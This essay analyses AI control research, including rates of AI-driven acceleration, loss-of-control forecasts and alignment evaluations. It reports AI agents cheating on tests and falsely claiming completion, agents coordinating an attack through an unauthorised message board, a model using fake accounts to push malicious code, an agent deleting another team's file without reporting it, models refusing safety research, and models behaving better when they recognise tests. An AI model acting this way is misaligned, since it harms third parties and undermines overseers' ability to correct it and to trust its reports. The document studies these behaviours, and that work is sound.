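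One part of the study came close to the developers' plan, because a slightly weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a general index of AI capability, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 per cent on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and a two-point gap in capability is very small. The result is encouraging for small steps, but it is little evidence of whether an AI system could align one far more capable than itself.

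### How much faster control research has to go

AI can evidently speed up some alignment research, but it speeds up capability research as well. Suppose that at the old pace dangerous AI is *D* years away and control is *C* years away. AI then makes progress in capability *a* times as fast and progress in control *b* times as fast. Dangerous AI now arrives after *D*/*a* years and control after *C*/*b* years, so control arrives first only if

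*C*/*b* < *D*/*a*.

If AI speeds up control and capability equally, it does not change which comes first. If control was going to be late, it will still be late, though by less. To come first, control has to speed up enough more than capability that *b*/*a* is greater than *C*/*D*.

In a hypothetical case, dangerous AI is six years away and control is 12 years away. AI then doubles the pace of capability progress, similar to the recent doubling reported by the evaluator METR. That leaves only three years for 12 years of control research, which must now go more than four times as fast as before to finish first.

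Even that assumes that AI can speed up all of the work. If AI cannot speed up three of the 12 years of work, those three years take up all the available time, and no value of *b* is large enough. In general, if AI cannot speed up *s* years of the work, control takes *s* + (*C* − *s*)/*b* years.

| Years of control work that AI cannot speed up | Speed-up needed if capability doubles its pace (3 years left) | Speed-up needed if capability keeps its old pace (6 years left) |
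|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 4 | More than 2 |
| 1 | More than 5.5 | More than 2.2 |
| 2 | More than 10 | More than 2.5 |
| 3 | No speed-up is enough | More than 3 |

Slow work raises the required speed-up much more when time is short. With three years left, going from no slow work to two years of it raises the required speed-up from 4 to 10. With six years left, the same change raises it only from 2 to 2.5. Automated research and slower capability progress therefore complement each other, and people who rely on automated research have good reason to want slower progress too.

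Some control work is probably slow. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and produced a score. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. They give this as a reason alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Laws and institutions also take time, and more AI researchers would not speed up parliamentary debate much.

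The size of *b* may also depend on the kind of work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capability experiments, so he expects AI to become good at both at about the same time. Conceptual work is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Both of Anthropic's experiments gave the agents a measure that people had already chosen, so they are evidence that *b* is large for part of the work but don't show how large it is for the rest.

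### Who checks the AI's work

Faster research helps only if somebody can tell which results are right. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, argue that AIs doing research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe even without trying to deceive them. People cannot safely test a powerful new system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and judge how much it proves. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that people make systematic errors when judging it. Capability researchers have an easier time because they can usually train a model, test it and see whether the score went up.

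Combining the evidence is also hard, because studies, like approaches to alignment, can all fail for the same reason. If five studies find a system safe and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong could be anywhere from one in 100,000, if their errors are independent, to one in ten, if they share a mistaken assumption. AI-generated studies are especially likely to share mistakes, because the agents that produce them share training data and often an underlying model.

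Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI mistakes will be harder to catch. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. The errors may also be unfamiliar. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases.

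The defenders' simplest answer is to have other AI systems watch the agents doing the research. In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the cheating produced a method that the study reported. But the detected cheating was fairly clumsy, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents were not trying hard to hide it. A monitor that looks for cheating would also miss an honest mistake if it made the same mistake itself.

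A better answer is to make AI systems good at the judgements that people find hard to check. Developers could train them on checkable tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break each hard judgement into parts that people can assess. The April experiment dealt with a version of this problem, and Anthropic hopes better methods for learning from a weak teacher will eventually let it train agents to evaluate fuzzier work. It also expects that checking results could become the main bottleneck, rather than thinking of ideas. If so, *b* will depend less on how many AI researchers there are than on how fast anyone can check their work.

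Cotton-Barratt offers the most promising version of the reply. He argues that automated experiments and engineering only have to keep AI systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe until other systems can do conceptual work well, at which point alignment should be approximately solved. This is much easier than solving alignment permanently, but it still requires good measures of safety before the AI systems that would be best at designing them exist. He warns that if the measures are poor, optimizing for the best score could make a system less aligned than following researchers' best guess.

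Handing research to AI systems would raise a further problem even if it succeeded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks how far the developers' plans amount to letting well-meaning AI systems take over the world, and says the companies have no better plan for superintelligence. People can hand over research without losing control as long as they can stop the AI systems and take the work back. But if they could no longer follow the research or reverse its results, the plan would have caused the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

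### Control as repeated correction

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid many of these difficulties because they do not expect AI to make one decisive leap. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around electric motors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the possibility that AGI has profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions.

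On this view, the important question is how much power people give AI systems, which is separate from how clever the systems are. A company can limit an AI agent's access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down. None of these measures has to be perfect or permanent. When one fails, people find out why and improve it, as Irving's team did when its polite model wrote racist poems. Control is then never solved on a particular date, so there is no *C* to put into the inequality. Control lasts as long as people correct each generation of systems before its faults do irreparable harm.

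Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, where they deny that there is any capability threshold at which AI will suddenly transform the world. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a formal reason to distrust such a threshold. A system can be general only relative to a range of tasks, a measure of success and a limit on time and computing power, so a claim that AGI has arrived can't be tested unless it specifies these. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also think that the idea of a single transformative step could be wrong, and that a series of large changes may be more likely.

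This is a good argument against treating an announcement of AGI as the deadline, but it does not remove the deadline. The time to loss of control ends when AI systems are able to stop people from correcting them, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. There is no exact level of capability at which this happens, but continued progress will still reach it. Majumdar's results also give a reason for caution about relying on correction, since they show that a system can meet a standard on one range of tasks and fail after an arbitrarily small change to that range. This is a worst case, and most small changes may be harmless, but it means that a good record in use does not guarantee good behaviour in new conditions.

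Progress through a series of changes can also be fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If developers need six months to find and fix a new kind of fault and a new generation of AI arrives every year, they can fix the faults in each generation before the next one arrives. If a new generation arrives every three months, two more will have appeared by the time the first fix is ready.

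Slow adoption may not help much here either, because the riskiest use of AI could be inside the companies that build it. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system, but a developer can use one for AI research the day it finishes training. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating this research, developers could make more algorithmic progress than they have since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented nearly a decade ago. In his interview with Patel, he also explained how a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control without first spreading through the economy.

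### When an early failure cannot be undone

Repeated correction has worked for aircraft, medicines and power stations because people survived the failures and learned from them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no such safe feedback loop, because the most important mistake is deploying a misaligned system in the belief that it is safe, which could be catastrophic before anyone notices. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Nobody could then use the failure to improve the next system.

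Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that no system will get that far. If an AI system had limited access and faced many independent safeguards and other AI systems working for its opponents, it would probably fail in smaller ways first, and people could learn from those failures. This reply is reasonable while AI systems are weak enough for the safeguards to hold, but it is much less persuasive about the kind of system MIRI fears, which would behave well until it could win and so produce few early failures to learn from.

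The dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems will ever be able to take power from people permanently. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, asks people who doubt this to consider separately what would follow if they were wrong. Everyone would then depend on the systems not wanting power, and a method that improves only through failure could not establish in advance that they don't want it.

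Repeated correction could still work if people can stop in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model of Carlsmith's that compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Safety research raises the first level and capability research raises the second. Whenever tests show that the second is about to overtake the first, the developer has to hold back until safety research catches up. A developer that can do this may be able to keep correcting its systems indefinitely, without ever reaching a final solution. But if a developer cannot hold back because its rivals would not wait, the tests would show only that it was about to lose control.

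## How fast loss of control is approaching

People can measure how fast AI systems are improving, though they can't directly measure the time to loss of control. Until recently, outsiders measured this improvement mainly by testing models after their release. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published the results of 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

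### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a great deal of internal Anthropic data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

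Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction matters because resisting human control would take skill at open-ended tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to those.

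The public part of the evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

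METR could see scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Some of the apparent acceleration could still have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate.

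METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. It thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

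Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, information that Anthropic said could help other developers go faster.

The redactions make the 80 per cent figure harder to assess than the estimate of the pace, because the public version omits METR's reasons for the figure, while readers can compare the pace with the benchmark scores. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions mattered, so its figure deserves more trust than a company's description of itself. But it is still a subjective estimate from evidence that almost nobody else can examine. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how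 it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, which could have provided evidence about both of the times that Russell compared.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

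Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

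She is probably right, but only narrowly. The policy requires only a plausible link to AI, and METR's findings provide one. The factor of two is less certain. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of that period, which METR considers possible, then a doubling by METR's measure is less than a doubling by the policy's. But Anthropic also reaches the threshold if it merely expects such a pace, and it is close to expecting one, since it warns investors that this may happen imminently.

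The threshold concerns the speed of progress, so a company could cross it while its models were still quite weak. Crossing it would not mean that Anthropic's models were dangerous. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

### From a doubling to tenfold faster researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, measured in effective compute, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's compute to match the newer model without better algorithms. If the newer model uses twice as much compute, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

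Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and training compute still contributes one, then doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of all progress, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

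Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and the compute for experiments are about equally important, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If there is no more compute than there would have been anyway, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

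Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to speed up their work more and more to keep the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, she estimates that the necessary speed-up is about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A researcher sped up this way would get more done than a team of ten, because ten people do less than ten times as much valuable work per hour as one.

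A small change in METR's figure changes the result a lot. The table applies Cotra's method to other values of that figure, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for half of progress and leaving out her allowance for new ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
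| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 thus becomes about 2.6 to 25. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, credit AI with a speed-up of 1.7, because METR attributed only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. That figure implies that researchers are about six times as fast. The result also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour counted for two thirds and compute for one third, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about five times the labour, rather than nine. So the calculation gives good reason to think that AI has sped up researchers by more than the headline figure, but the tenfold estimate is very rough.

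### Self-reports, task lengths and AI-led research

Cotra notes that her estimate fits Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

It had good reason to. In a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, METR found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. AI has improved so much since the trial that it very probably saves researchers time now. But if people can be wrong about whether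 AI helps them at all, they can easily mistake a factor of six for a factor of 12.

An outside estimate from earlier in 2026 also makes the tenfold figure surprising. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering is only part of research, but AI should help a lot with it. If the estimate was right, a tenfold speed-up of researchers by October would be a very large change within months.

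METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not rely on self-reports. In March 2025, METR found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. By mid-2026, it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least four doublings in about 16 months, or at least one every four months.

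But 16 hours was near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test that runs out of difficult tasks can show that AI has passed a certain level but not by how much, so the measure is becoming less useful as it becomes more important to know how capable AI is.

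Anthropic has also published figures on its real research which, according to Lifland and colleagues, show how the percentage of research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

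Revenue can be a misleading guide, although it might seem more objective because customers pay for AI only if it is useful to them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster even though neither company sped up. In December 2026 Fortune carried a report that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

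Slower revenue growth would be some evidence that AI is becoming useful more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. It would be weaker evidence that loss of control is approaching more slowly, because developers can use new models in their own research before releasing them.

### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

Cotra's most alarming conclusion is that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers further so that they build still better AI sooner. She calls this a naive extrapolation. Christiano is more cautious and puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three.

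How soon superintelligence arrives depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is five years away at the old pace, and that the first year's worth of progress now takes six months, in line with the doubling in pace that METR measured. If each later year's worth also takes six months, superintelligence arrives in two and a half years. If each takes half as long as the one before, it arrives in just under 12 months. If each takes 10 per cent longer than the one before because ideas are getting harder to find, it arrives in about three years.

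Tom Davidson, who studies how automation could speed up AI progress, breaks the loop into parts in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). More capable AI does more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that capability now turns into labour very efficiently. He is less sure that labour will keep turning into progress, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. Progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against economists who expected compute to be a strict limit from the start, but doesn't rule out a limit later. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only by training at larger scales, so faster thinking alone might not be enough.

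Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks the world could not handle that pace either.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons include diminishing returns to impressive benchmark results and the exponentially growing resources that developers need to keep up the pace. He added that real research is harder than benchmarks, and cited data from OpenAI as evidence that the loop is weak. He also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but he was writing in September, and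 METR's later assessment weakens that argument. It does not refute his main point, since AI can double the pace of progress once without the loop being strong enough to double it again. Naam warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has brought its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

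This forecast does not depend entirely on compounding. Lifland and colleagues get late 2027 by assuming that the recent pace stays constant, and mid-2028 by extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity. But both methods assume that recent trends will continue up to full automation, even though the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's assessment. A result that unexpected is a reason to distrust the model, but also to check the measurement before relying heavily on it.

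### What loss of control would require

An AI system can be excellent at research without being able to resist human control. To cause loss of control, AI systems would have to keep operating while developers, and probably governments, tried to stop them. They would need computers that people could not switch off, or a way to keep people from noticing the danger or acting on it. Irving's list of hacking, persuasion, concealed thinking and coordination is a reasonable guide to the skills involved, but nobody knows how much of each would be enough.

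The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-known sign that AI agents already have some of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff, one of them Cotra, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but together they pursued goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

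The attack shows that AI agents can get around a safeguard and work together against people's wishes without anyone telling them to. But their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation they were taking, a much more limited goal than seizing power. People also kept enough control to examine the agents' reasoning afterwards. The evidence about manipulation is similar. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Tricking one person for a short time is much easier than deceiving a whole company, or a government that has been warned.

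Cotra considers METR's acceleration assessment a much bigger update about AI risk than the attack she helped to investigate. This makes sense if the main question is how much time is left. The attack showed what agents could do in July, when they were still far from being able to take over, while the acceleration affects how soon much more capable agents will exist.

The time between the automation of research and AI being able to resist people depends on how fast progress is after automation. Suppose that this would take two years at the old pace, which is again an invented number. Davidson expects progress to be two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, which would shorten the two years to between eight months and a year. At ten times the old pace, it would take about ten weeks. Either would leave little time to find and correct faults.

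Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until a "point of no return", when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until a visible takeover. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but considers it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. Loss of control would fall between the point of no return and the visible takeover if AI systems became able to resist people some time before they did so. Someone can therefore expect automated AI research in 2027 without expecting loss of control that year.

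How capable AI systems must be for people to lose control of them also depends on people's defences. Better safeguards, such as those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would therefore delay loss of control, at least until AI systems became capable enough to defeat them.

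## How far the control problem has been solved

People who agree about the state of AI control research can still disagree by decades about when the problem will be solved, because they have different definitions of a solution.

### Four possible standards

The easiest standard for solving the control problem is that AI models behave well when people test them. Reliable detection is harder, because people would have to notice nearly all misbehaviour in time to stop it. Methods that still work on AI systems smarter than their overseers are harder again. The most demanding standard is a proof, or a similar guarantee, that a system will stay under human control.

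Good behaviour and reliable detection in today's models are useful, but they would not solve the control problem, which requires a method that still works on smarter systems. Russell also asks for a guarantee, while Großmann argues that nobody can give a general one.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests counting alignment as solved when the existential risk from the arrival of superintelligence falls to a level such as one in 1,000. Its estimate of about 50 years to reach that level is based on a starting risk of 50 per cent and a guess that each year of research removes about one percentage point. The table keeps the same starting risk but varies the level of risk people accept. Its last column replaces the steady fall with an invented one, in which each decade of research halves the risk.

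| Risk that people accept | Years needed if the risk falls one point a year | Years needed if the risk halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 23 |
| 1% | 49 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 90 |

If the risk halves every decade, people who accept a 10 per cent risk wait 23 years and people who insist on 0.1 per cent wait 90. The standard matters less if the risk falls by the same amount each decade, because the last percentage point is then as easy to remove as the first. But researchers usually solve the easier problems first, so the last part of the work probably takes longer.

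### How current models behave

By the easiest standard, some models are doing fairly well and others badly. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in its tests. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. Agents cheated by tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

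| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Still, the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance, so capable AI does not have to cheat as often as the worst models do.

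The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied much more serious misbehaviour that it had discovered by accident. In July 2026 it was giving models a hacking challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 with its Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, pressured the project's maintainer through fake accounts and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants.

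During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If this was a mistake, good evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by restarting the run in a simulation from a point just before the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, models condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer.

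After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it attacked every time, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions was less widespread when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

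Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often inferred from a file named CLAUDE.md that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use AI assistants have such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also made more such arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. This matters for control because a model can evidently say correctly what it should do and then do something else during a long, difficult task.

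The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might find a way round them.

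### Models that recognise a test

Some of the fall from 60 per cent to zero among Anthropic's models may be real progress, but a test predicts how a model will behave elsewhere only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often, and models that did so generally did not attack.

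Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment, because a model that recognises more tests can attack less often in them without being better aligned. Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of runs when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, it attacks in about 59 per cent of runs. If its successor recognises 98 per cent, the successor attacks in about 1 per cent, even though its behaviour outside tests is just as bad. The newer models' stated reasons for holding back are some evidence of real improvement, but they are self-reported.

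A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse in a test than it is, because it may attack targets it thinks are imaginary more readily than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is therefore hard to interpret, since the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. This is little reassurance, though, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing around it is real.

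Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model may behave well only to pass the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four models acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused to help with safety research. This is reassuring about fairly obvious sabotage by those models, but the same result would be much less reassuring for a model that could recognise the test and had a reason to pass it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests of this kind "still nascent" and harder than capability tests, because they have to establish what a model will do rather than what it can do.

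### What training has achieved

Developers mainly rely on training to produce the behaviour they intend. In an August study, Chen and colleagues found that AI agents could develop training methods that reduced ten known faults, so researchers can make progress on a fault once they know how to measure it. Results from the newer Claude models also suggest that training can help with faults found in use. Tests can at least stop some failures from reaching the public, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

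But training can also create the problem. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model can often complete a task more easily by cheating. Faisal describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours finishing the task also explains Mythos 5's faulty reasoning, though they had no access to its training and call their evidence indirect. If they are right, developers cannot fix such behaviour just by adding examples of good conduct, because another part of the training keeps rewarding the opposite.

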